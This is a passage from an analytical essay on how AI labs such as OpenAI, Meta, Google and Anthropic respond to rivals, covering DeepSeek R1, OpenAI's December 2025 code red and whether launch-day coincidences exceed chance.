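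There is better evidence for a smaller change, in how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed users. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning at launch, partly so that competitors could not train on it. R1 showed its reasoning, and people liked reading it. Answering questions on Reddit on 31 January, Altman said OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version, and he credited R1 with the change. OpenAI did so within a week, even though this gave away something it had said it wanted to protect.

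Deep research, which OpenAI launched on 2 February, is the hardest case to judge. It is an agent, a model that takes many steps by itself, and it searches the web for up to half an hour before writing a report with citations. OpenAI can't have developed it in response to DeepSeek, although The Washington Times (2025) called it OpenAI's answer to DeepSeek. Isa Fulford, who helped build it, said three weeks after the launch that the work had begun about a year earlier (Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*). Fulford had already used the tool for months.

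OpenAI had not announced a launch date for deep research before R1, so Altman could have moved it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI announced a 30 January meeting with officials in Washington along with its economic blueprint, which came out on 13 January. According to Axios, its product chief, Kevin Weil, was to demonstrate abilities there that OpenAI planned to introduce in the first quarter. The public launch followed three days after the meeting. If the original plan was for March, R1 may have brought the launch forward by a few weeks. Fulford's team was in Japan, where it was already Monday morning, which may explain a Sunday launch that otherwise looks rushed.

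OpenAI released its strongest reasoning model, the full o3, later than planned rather than earlier. In December the company had said that o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini. Altman then dropped the plan to release it separately, but later revived it, and the model came out on 16 April.

R1 may also have influenced OpenAI's policy on open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. On 31 January Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (AFP, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025) and needed a new strategy, though he added that this was not the top priority. OpenAI announced an open model two months later and released two in August. Fortune (2025) quotes an expert who doubted that this was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. He pointed to customers who need to run a model in their own data centre or on a device, which OpenAI's closed models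 did not allow. Both reasons probably mattered. Customers already had this need before R1, which then made the gap in OpenAI's range embarrassing.

### Meta's war rooms and Meta's budget

Meta was more exposed than OpenAI because it had built its reputation in AI on Llama, the leading family of open models, and DeepSeek was giving away a better model. The Information reported on 26 January that Meta had set up four emergency teams, or "war rooms", to study DeepSeek. Two were working out how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and running its models, one was looking at what data it might have used, and one was considering how to restructure Llama. The site also reported that Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had told colleagues he was worried that the next Llama would not perform as well as DeepSeek's model.

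Meta was clearly reacting to DeepSeek when it set up four teams to study the rival's model, and it did so before the sell-off. DeepSeek's effect on Meta's launches is less clear. Meta had planned to release Llama 4 early in the year and released it on 5 April. The Information reported that Meta had delayed it at least twice, partly because of weak results in reasoning and mathematics, and that Meta would borrow technical ideas from DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have slowed Meta down by raising the standard a new model had to reach, although disappointing results would have been a problem in any case.

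Meta's spending plan became news in the same few days as the war rooms, but it is very unlikely to have been a response to R1. On Friday 24 January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would spend $60 to $65 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, up from about $39 billion the year before. R1 had been released only four days earlier, which is too short a time to draw up a budget of that size, and Meta had told investors in October to expect significant growth in spending. The announcement also came three days before Nvidia's fall, so it can't have been a response to that. If a rival influenced the timing, OpenAI is a better candidate, because on 21 January it had announced Stargate, a plan with partners to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

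### Why a cheaper rival did not reduce spending

If investors had been right on 27 January, the companies would have trimmed their plans. They did the opposite, as their own announcements and accounts show:

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025 | Date of plan | Spent in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $39 billion | $60–65 billion | 24 January | $72 billion |
| Alphabet | $53 billion | $75 billion | 4 February | $91 billion |
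| Amazon | $83 billion | about $100 billion | 6 February | about $131 billion |

Alphabet's plan is the most informative, because eight days after the sell-off the company said it would spend $75 billion, when analysts had expected about $58 billion. Microsoft had said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion in its financial year, and it kept to that. In February, though, analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, reported that Microsoft had cancelled some leases on American data centres. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its pace in some places but that its overall plan had not changed.

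Satya Nadella had given a reason to expect this the night before the sell-off, when he cited the Jevons paradox. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, a Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The paradox depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the cost of an answer falls by half and people ask for three times as many answers, total spending rises by 50%. If they ask for only one and a half times as many, it falls by a quarter. Nadella expected the first outcome, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in others expecting it too, because it sells computing capacity.

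A second explanation, which Dario Amodei gave in an essay at the end of January, is that a company competing to have the best model will use a cheaper method to build a better model rather than to save money. This explanation does not depend on gaining customers. Amodei also wrote that V3's cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs, so it was no reason to rethink a budget. Altman made a similar point in a follow-up to his post, writing that having more computing power mattered more than ever. Because DeepSeek had published its method, American companies could apply it on far more chips than DeepSeek had.

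In Richardson's equations, a cheaper method reduces the drag term because each step forward takes less money and fewer chips. A rival's low prices may increase drag by cutting into revenue, as investors feared would happen to OpenAI and its suppliers. The first effect was evidently stronger in 2025. But the budget increases also came from plans the companies had made before R1, and none has shown that it would have spent less without DeepSeek. R1 probably did not slow the buildup, but there is little sign that it accelerated it.

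### Rivalry inside China

DeepSeek had already started a price war in China in May 2024. On 6 May it released V2, a model with a new method of compressing the data that a language model stores about text it has already processed. This made V2 much cheaper to run, and DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens. On 15 May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main model at 0.8 yuan. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, to 0.5 yuan, and within hours Baidu made two of its models free. Tencent cut its prices the next day.

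The order and speed of these price cuts are stronger evidence of a competitive reaction than anything in the American case. Baidu's same-day response is unlikely to have been a coincidence. Falling costs would have lowered prices eventually, but not by 97% in a day at one company and to zero at another a few hours later.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication 36Kr that July that DeepSeek had simply worked out its costs and added a modest margin, and that he was surprised others cared so much about price. He thought the large companies had higher costs than DeepSeek and were selling at a loss to win users, as internet companies had done before. If he was right, DeepSeek's first price cut came from its own technical improvement, and the others' cuts were reactions. The larger companies also had another reason to cut prices, because cheap models attract customers to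 their cloud services.

Alibaba's release of Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January 2025 is weaker evidence, though the press gave it more weight. The release came on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday, and Alibaba announced that the model outperformed DeepSeek-V3. The date suggests pressure, but Alibaba had pretrained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens, which no company could do in the nine days after R1. It had also released a new generation of models just before the previous Lunar New Year. DeepSeek probably influenced little beyond the day of the release and the choice of comparison.

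Baidu made a bigger change. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued throughout 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. In mid-February 2025 Baidu announced that its chatbot would be free from April and that it would open its next main model at the end of June. Other companies adopted R1 itself. Tencent added it to its own chatbot in February, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had offered it to cloud customers within ten days of its release. Companies can adopt a rival's open model, whereas a state can't download a rival's new missile, so an open model is less threatening to companies that sell services than to those that sell models.

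Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek operate under the same government and compete for many of the same customers, and OpenAI did not offer its services in China. Their price cuts show that AI companies react strongly to one another even without rivalry between states. That rivalry still affected Chinese AI development, because American export controls limited the chips these companies could buy and gave them an extra reason to be efficient.

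### What governments said

President Trump called DeepSeek's model a "positive development" and "a wakeup call for our industries" (Axios, *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*, 2025). "Sputnik moment", the other prominent phrase that week, came from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, rather than from a government. He used it on 26 January to compare R1 with the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

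Trump spoke on the evening of 27 January, after the market had closed. By then Altman had promised o3-mini to free users, Zuckerberg had announced his budget and Meta had set up its war rooms, so Trump's remark can't have caused any of these. It may have made it easier for companies to present their existing plans as a national duty by pointing to China, which became common later.

### DeepSeek in 2026

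None of DeepSeek's later releases caused a shock as large as R1's. It released updates through 2025, and its next main version, V4, arrived as a preview on 24 April 2026, sixteen months after V3. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek said the model beat two Chinese rivals, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, on several tests, and beat Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) described the release as part of a competition among Chinese developers on capability and price. An October update made the model faster and its answers shorter, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

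These releases do not seem to have set off anything like the sell-off or the war rooms of January 2025. R1 had surprised people who thought that Chinese companies were well behind and that a leading model had to be very expensive to train. By 2026 American companies expected capable, cheap Chinese models and could plan for them, which makes any reaction harder to see.

The clearest new response was an order the US Department of Homeland Security issued in October 2026, which restricts DeepSeek and its models in purchases by civilian federal agencies (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). DeepSeek has meanwhile become more like the companies it unsettled. By November it had raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion), with Tencent and the battery maker CATL as lead investors, according to *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. That is more than 2,000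 times the cost DeepSeek had published for V3's final training run.

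## OpenAI's code red after Gemini 3, December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red, an internal order to put responding to a competitive threat ahead of other work. The threat came mainly from Google, which had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, and much of the press called it the company's answer to Gemini 3, which OpenAI denied. The memo led OpenAI to reassign staff and computing power, but the company had almost certainly trained GPT-5.2 before Gemini 3 came out, so Google's launch could not have changed much about the model except its release date.

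### What alarmed OpenAI

Gemini 3 set a record on MathArena Apex, a test of especially hard questions from recent mathematics contests, and beat competing models on several programming tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Google added the model to its search engine on the day of its release. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, wrote that he had used ChatGPT daily for three years but, after two hours with Gemini 3, was "not going back". Altman publicly called Gemini 3 a great model.

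OpenAI may have worried more about how Google had improved Gemini 3 than about the model's scores. Google credited part of the improvement to better pretraining, which many people in the industry thought had little left to offer. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) mentions rumours that many of OpenAI's large pretraining runs that year had produced models no better than the old ones. If the rumours were true, OpenAI could not copy Google's pretraining improvements in a few weeks of hard work.

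Google's app was also growing quickly, from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Gemini 3 came out in November, too late to have caused this growth. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* links the growth to Nano Banana, an image generator that Google released in August. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Its lead was larger than the difference between the two figures, because a weekly count leaves out many people who use an app only once a month.

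Kahn and colleagues cite estimates from the analytics firm SimilarWeb that web visits to ChatGPT fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini rose by 14% to 1.35 billion. November is a day shorter than October, so if the October total was close to 6 billion, ChatGPT's daily visits hardly changed.

Even a pause in growth was a problem for OpenAI. The Daily Upside noted that the company had promised to spend $1.4 trillion on computing through 2033 and had revenue of about $20 billion in 2025. It needed investors to believe that ChatGPT would keep growing, which made it more sensitive to a rival's success than a profitable company would have been.

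Alarm at OpenAI had been growing for weeks. eWeek reports that the company had declared a "code orange" in October, before Gemini 3 was released. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman warned staff of "temporary economic headwinds" and "rough vibes" from Google's resurgence in a memo shortly before the code red. A week before the code red, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and said that it beat Gemini 3 on several tests of coding and computer use.

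### What the memo changed

The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported the memo the day after Altman sent it. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote. According to the Associated Press's (2025) summary of the Journal's account, OpenAI would delay work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The priorities were ChatGPT's speed and reliability, how well it adapted to each user, and the range of questions it would answer. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) adds image generation, where Nano Banana had hurt OpenAI.

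Altman temporarily moved people between teams and set up daily calls, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. A Bloomberg source separately confirmed that the memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The Journal later reported that Altman had also told teams to pause work on the video app Sora and on longer-term research towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do (relayed in Keegan, *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*).

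The delay is good evidence that OpenAI changed its plans. It had introduced Pulse and its shopping features only months before, and its plan to show advertisements had leaked that same week. OpenAI also hoped advertising would be one of the main ways to pay for its computing, so it gave up something of value by waiting. The wait was short, however, and OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026.

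The evidence of motive is nearly as good, because Altman was writing to colleagues, though he must have known that the memo would leak, as his previous one had. Some people at OpenAI, however, said the alert was meant to address an internal problem. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it a way of forcing the company to focus, in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI's other work had been distracting the staff. OpenAI had launched a browser, a video app and a shopping service within a few months, and might have needed to cut back even without competition from Google.

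Google's launch probably determined when OpenAI cut back on other projects and how sharply. Managers were already worried about ChatGPT, as the October alert shows, and without Gemini 3 they might have trimmed a project or two instead of postponing the advertising business. But the code red mostly redistributed OpenAI's existing effort. The company moved staff and chips to ChatGPT from other projects, and if the Journal is right, some of those projects were long-term research. In Richardson's terms, a reaction like this need not raise a company's total effort.

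### Whether GPT-5.2 was a response

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, told reporters at the launch on 11 December that GPT-5.2 was not a direct response to Gemini 3. Simo said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) points out that the model must therefore have been complete before Altman declared the code red.

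The memo supports Simo on this point. In it, Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said that it already beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, so the model must have already existed when he wrote the memo.

However, Gemini 3 came out 13 days before the memo, so the model could predate the code red but not Gemini 3. "Several weeks" of customer testing might mean three, which would take it back only to about the day of Google's launch. The training data are stronger evidence that OpenAI began the model before Gemini 3 came out. Willison (2025) notes in *GPT-5.2* that the model's knowledge ends on 31 August 2025, while that of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 ended on 30 September 2024. OpenAI had therefore trained GPT-5.2 on eleven months of newer material, and Aidan Clark, its vice president for training, said that the improvements included pretraining. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2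 launched only 23 days apart, which was too little time for OpenAI to gather new data, train a model on it, test it and give it to customers for several weeks.

OpenAI could have trained the model in expectation of Gemini 3, since people in the industry knew that Google was working on a new model. No memo or testimony shows that OpenAI did so, and it would have trained a successor to GPT-5 anyway.

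Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) quotes Tom Warren of The Verge, who heard from sources that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December and that "pressure from competitors has moved the release forward" to the 9th. TechCrunch reported that some employees had asked for a later date so that they could improve the model further, according to Aggregoctt's repost of its article, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*.

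These reports may conflict with Simo's account less than they seem to. Simo denied that the code red had set the launch date. Warren's sources blamed pressure from competitors, which began before the code red, and OpenAI had already settled on the second week of December when Altman wrote the memo. Simo also had a strong reason to deny that the launch was rushed, because a new lawsuit that day accused OpenAI of contributing to a murder-suicide through ChatGPT's conversations with a disturbed user. Warren's sources were anonymous, and he warned in his article, which Awesome Capital (2025) reposted, that OpenAI's dates often shift because of technical problems, server shortages or rivals' announcements. The launch came two days after the date he gave.

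OpenAI probably brought the launch forward, though not by much. A company is unlikely to release a major model between Christmas and New Year, so "later in December" most likely meant the week or so after the 11th.

OpenAI had planned most of the shortening between its releases before it moved the launch date of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 followed 29 days later. 9to5Mac noted the shorter gap ahead of the launch, and some people have taken the spacing as a sign of a larger acceleration. But a launch on Christmas Eve would still have come only 42 days after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also had different data cut-offs, which suggests that OpenAI was working on both at once.

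None of the reports says that OpenAI cut its safety tests to meet the earlier date. Simo said that the company released models only when it was confident that staff had followed the safety procedures. The employees who wanted more time reportedly wanted it to improve the model, and an extra week or two might have gone into safety or into other work.

### What came of it

GPT-5.2 put OpenAI back in the lead, according to the company's own figures. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in fields such as law and accounting, the model matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, more than 12 points above Gemini 3 Pro.

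Outside testers found a smaller lead for GPT-5.2. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 at its highest setting tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 62 on a coding index from the firm Artificial Analysis, two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 96% for Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI released a new image generator on 16 December. Kahn and colleagues describe it as an attempt to match the excitement over Nano Banana. Image generation was on the memo's list, so the generator is more plausibly a product of the code red than GPT-5.2 is. Two weeks is too short to build such a model from scratch, but the extra staff could have refined it and sped up its release.

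OpenAI planned for the code red to last eight weeks, longer than usual because of the holidays, and to end in late January with a second large product update. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). The alert was only ten days old, so it can explain little of the mild outcome. Altman was also speaking on television beside the chief executive of Disney, which had just agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, so he was unlikely to admit any loss of users to Google. A week later, he conceded that Gemini 3 had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products.

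### An alarm that OpenAI rings often

The December alert was the first to attract wide attention, but OpenAI had declared several before. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company did so when it wanted "this focusing effort on one particular topic" (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Altman said on a podcast that DeepSeek had prompted one early in 2025. This adds to the evidence that R1 changed OpenAI's priorities, though he didn't say which launches the alert affected. Kahn and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude had prompted another.

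Altman expected to declare a code red "once, maybe twice a year, for a long time", according to *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025). He compared a new competitor to a pandemic, in which early action matters far more than later action. He said the alerts usually lasted six or eight weeks. Two eight-week alerts would put OpenAI under a code red for nearly a third of the year.

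A company that acts on this principle will respond to many threats that turn out to be minor, because it has to move before it knows how serious they are. Because emergencies are declared so often, the label alone is also poor evidence of how seriously a company takes a threat, and the work its staff stopped doing is better evidence. An executive who declares an emergency twice a year may be using it as an ordinary management tool, as Mark Zuckerberg did with his "lockdowns" at Facebook more than a decade ago, when Google was building a rival social network.

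### Alarms over Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI changed direction again, in response to the popularity of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, with developers and businesses. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Simo told staff at a company meeting that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI must not miss its chance because of "side quests". Managers were deciding which projects to cut. Simo did not formally declare a new alert, but said OpenAI was "acting as if it's a code red" and doubted that declaring codes for everything was useful (Futurism's *Code Crimson*).

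The December memo had put consumer ChatGPT first, but three and a half months later OpenAI was turning towards coding and business customers, where Anthropic was strong. OpenAI had set its priorities according to which rival seemed more dangerous, though it also had an internal reason for the change. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) takes the change as a sign of where the money in AI lies, and Lightcap had said in December that he woke up every day thinking about business customers. OpenAI had delayed advertising for only a few weeks, but by April it had shut down Sora to free computing power for other models, according to The Decoder.

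Google also reacted to Anthropic. In April, four months after Gemini 3 had alarmed OpenAI, The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" to improve Gemini's programming, partly because its own researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin took part directly and wrote in an internal memo that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", meaning the ability to carry out long tasks unaided. The reports do not call this effort a code red.

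Google visibly changed its plans by forming a new team, and Brin's private memo records a motive. But rivalry was only part of the reason for the team. Keegan reports in *Google DeepMind builds “strike team” to catch up to Anthropic models* that its goal was an AI system that can improve itself. Google would have had reason to want such a system even if Anthropic had never released Claude Code, but it might not have assembled a special team to build one that spring.

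## Launches on the same day

OpenAI probably moved GPT-5.2 by a week or two in response to Google. Journalists often claim that companies chose the exact day of other launches to overshadow a rival's news. Of the four best-known pairs since 2024, only one, GPT-4o and Google's developer conference, has much evidence of deliberate timing. Companies now launch so often that some launches would coincide by chance.

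### Four pairs

On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5, a language model that could take in up to a million tokens at once, or about 700,000 words according to AI Business' *OpenAI Debuts ‘Insane Quality’ Video Generation Model*. A few hours later, as Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Sora for video, Gemini 1.5's infinite context* notes, OpenAI showed Sora, which turns a written description into a video of up to a minute. *Latest and Greatest* (2024) reproduces a post by Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, who wrote that Gemini 1.5 "has its spotlight stolen today".

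OpenAI could have been reacting to Google, because a company can publish a finished set of videos within hours. But there is no known record of an earlier plan for Sora's announcement, or of anyone at OpenAI mentioning Google's. OpenAI could have announced Sora on almost any day, since it gave the model only to a select group of testers. Subscribers had to wait until December, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025). Even if OpenAI did choose the day because of Google, customers didn't get Sora any sooner as a result.

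The evidence about GPT-4o is better. Google was due to open I/O, its yearly developer conference, on 14 May 2024. On 10 May OpenAI announced an event for the 13th, which TechRadar's *How to watch today’s big OpenAI launch* (2024) described as an attempt to upstage Google. At the event, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported that it was faster and cheaper than its predecessor. Google showed a similar assistant, Project Astra, the next day. Fortune (2024) says OpenAI timed the demonstration to draw attention away from Google, while Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, say only that it may have had that effect.

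Google announces the date of I/O well in advance, so OpenAI had time to schedule its own event around it. OpenAI may also have cared more about launching that week than about which product it launched. The press had reported before the event that OpenAI would launch a competitor to Google's search engine that week, according to 9to5Google's *OpenAI confirms May 13 event for ‘some ChatGPT and GPT-4 updates’*, but Altman denied that the event would include one. If the earlier reports were right, OpenAI kept the week and changed the product. The date was firm, because staff rushed the safety tests to meet it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. A firm date is consistent with a plan to launch before Google, although companies fix dates for other reasons too.

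OpenAI did not do this regularly. BGR's *Will ChatGPT Steal Google's Thunder Again Ahead Of I/O 2025?* (2025) found no sign of another OpenAI event on the day before that year's Google I/O. In 2026, I/O was in May, and OpenAI released no main model between 23 April and 9 July.

The third pair came on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) confirms the date. According to the blog post by Editor J (2026), in *Same-Day Showdown*, the top score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, changed hands within 30 minutes. OODA Loop asserts that OpenAI timed its announcement to land at the same moment as Anthropic's, but gives no source for this. (It also puts the launches on a Wednesday, when they came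 on a Thursday.)

Thirty minutes was long enough for OpenAI to release a finished model after seeing Anthropic's launch, so it may have been waiting for Anthropic. It was far too short to improve a model's score, so OpenAI must have had its result ready. Both companies also had advertisements in the Super Bowl that Sunday, which gave them another reason to launch that week. If each had picked a weekday that week at random, they would have had a one in five chance of picking the same day.

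Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that the same two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, smaller relatives of the flagship it had released on 3 September, at half the promotional price of the older GPT-5.6.

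No report says that either company moved its date, and OpenAI often follows a flagship with cheaper versions, so its launch fitted an existing pattern. The prices are more likely than the date to have been a reaction, because Nolan quotes an economist at Ramp, which handles business spending, who described the two companies as engaged in a price war. But both companies attributed the lower prices to more efficient models, and both had customers who had begun to watch their bills. Nolan's story on both launches also appeared at 2 p.m. in New York, so whichever company launched second had at most a few hours to change its price that day. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released two models on 22 September as well, so a shared launch date is not enough to show that one company was reacting to another.

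### How many pairs chance would produce

Two companies that each launch ten times a year will, on average, launch on the same working day by chance 0.4 times a year (10 × 10 / 250). Four such companies make six pairs, so the average rises to 2.4. Counting launches one working day apart as well triples this to about 7, because each launch can then match another on any of three days.

Real companies launch at different rates, and any count depends on what qualifies as a launch. Epoch AI, a research group, classes a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. That definition suits studies of computing power, but it could exclude cheap models such as GPT-6 Sol, which are important here. The dates below are instead the days on which three companies first released a main language model, even if only to selected customers. They exclude image generators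 and the smallest models, such as Anthropic's Haiku.

| Company | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 27 Feb, 14 Apr, 16 Apr, 5 Aug, 7 Aug, 12 Nov, 11 Dec | 5 Feb, 5 Mar, 23 Apr, 9 Jul, 3 Sep, 22 Sep, 29 Sep, 17 Nov |
| Google | 30 Jan, 5 Feb, 25 Mar, 17 Apr, 18 Nov, 17 Dec | 19 Feb, 19 May, 21 Jul, 13 Aug, 2 Sep, 30 Sep, 28 Oct, 12 Nov, 18 Nov |
| Anthropic | 24 Feb, 22 May, 5 Aug, 29 Sep, 24 Nov | 5 Feb, 17 Feb, 7 Apr, 16 Apr, 28 May, 9 Jun, 24 Jul, 1 Sep, 22 Sep, 28 Sep, 9 Nov |

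For 2025, the expected number of shared days is (7 × 6 + 7 × 5 + 6 × 5) / 250, or about 0.4. For 2026, it is (8 × 9 + 8 × 11 + 9 × 11) / 230, or about 1.1. The divisor for 2026 is 230 because about that many working days had passed by the end of November.

| | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launches | 18 | 28 |
| Shared days expected by chance | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Actual shared days | 1 | 2 |
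| Pairs within one working day expected by chance | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Actual pairs within one working day | 2 | 7 |

The shared day in 2025 was 5 August, when OpenAI released its open models and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Three shared days in two years is about twice the number expected by chance, but chance alone would produce three or more about one time in five.

Even this comparison overstates the evidence that companies time their launches against each other, because it treats all weekdays alike. Of the 46 launches, 31 came on a Tuesday or a Thursday and only one on a Friday. Companies that favor the same weekdays will launch on the same day more often by chance. Allowing for this raises the expected number of shared days over the two years from about 1.6 to 2.1.

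The three companies had nine pairs of launches on the same or neighbouring working days. Chance would produce 4.7 on average, and nine or more only about one time in twenty. Five of the nine pairs fell in September 2026, when the companies made eight launches in 21 working days. Eight launches scattered at random over that month would give about three such pairs, so most of September's pairs can be explained by how busy the month was. That leaves the question of why the companies launched so much that month.

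The count can't rule out deliberate timing either. If OpenAI had purposely matched two rival launches in 2026, the expected total would have risen from about one shared day to three, but chance alone produces three or more in roughly one year in ten. A company that avoided its rivals' launch days would lower the count and could hide another company's attempts to match them. The count also excludes reactions that take longer than a day, as with GPT-5.2. For any single pair of launches, a message asking to move one of the dates to match the other would be better evidence than the whole table.

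### Why launches bunch together

Government permission may explain why three AI companies launched models on Thursday 9 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 became available that day, and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) opened Grok 4.5 to the public. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* remarked that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. Companies waiting for the same officials may end up launching together. Whether that happened here depends on when each company got its answer.

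Something similar may explain the September launches. In mid-August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) described a lull in which OpenAI and Anthropic were holding models back and the White House was planning to vet new ones. Siegler also considered more ordinary explanations, such as a shortage of computing capacity. Whatever the cause, companies that hold models back in the same month are likely to release them close together.

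Companies' launch dates depend more on conferences than on what rivals do. OpenAI held its developer conference on 29 September 2026. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but withheld it just before the event because of poor results on safety measures. OpenAI kept the conference date and launched GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the day before the conference, and Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon the day after. Either company may have timed its release around OpenAI's event, but Anthropic had already promised Sonnet 5.5 within weeks when it launched Opus 5.5, so the model was due around then anyway.

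Chip deliveries can help explain why several launches fall in the same season, but rarely why two fall on the same day. Companies that receive a new generation of chips in the same quarter may finish training in the same season, but a week's delay at either company is enough to separate their launches.

Holidays slightly increase the number of same-day launches expected by chance. None of the three companies released a main model before 30 January in either year. Leaving out those four weeks raises the expected number by nearly a tenth, because the same launches fall on fewer days.

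### What a company gains from the date

A company that launches a day before a rival shapes what people see as new. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google showed its talking assistant, and Google's product looked like a response even though Google can't have built it overnight. The benefit is greatest when the rival has invited the press to a conference and can't change the date.

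A company that launches just after a rival can see the rival's test scores and prices before publishing its own, and it can claim the top of a ranking that the rival has only just reached. If its own scores are worse, it can wait. Sora also benefited because a video is easier to admire than a longer memory for text. It got more attention that day than Gemini 1.5, although according to Interconnects, Gemini 1.5 might well change how people used language models more than Sora would.

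Attention of this kind mostly moves from one company to another, and it is worth less than influence over customers' decisions. A business that has just read about a cheaper Claude may start planning a switch, and a cheaper GPT on the same morning gives it a reason to compare the two first. This is a better commercial reason than headlines for the September pair of launches, since Nolan describes both companies as fighting over businesses that were becoming careful about cost. It would also justify moving a launch by several days, because few businesses change suppliers within a day.

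None of these benefits requires a company to build anything faster. It can finish a model at its usual speed and then choose a launch day within the following few weeks. But if it picks the day before the work is finished, every delay in training leaves less time for the remaining work, which is usually testing. A company that schedules a launch around a rival's conference can therefore end up shortening the work, even though it set out only to choose a date. Fortune reported that constant pressure to release products such as GPT-4o and o1 was straining OpenAI's research and safety teams.

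### Google's four models in seven weeks

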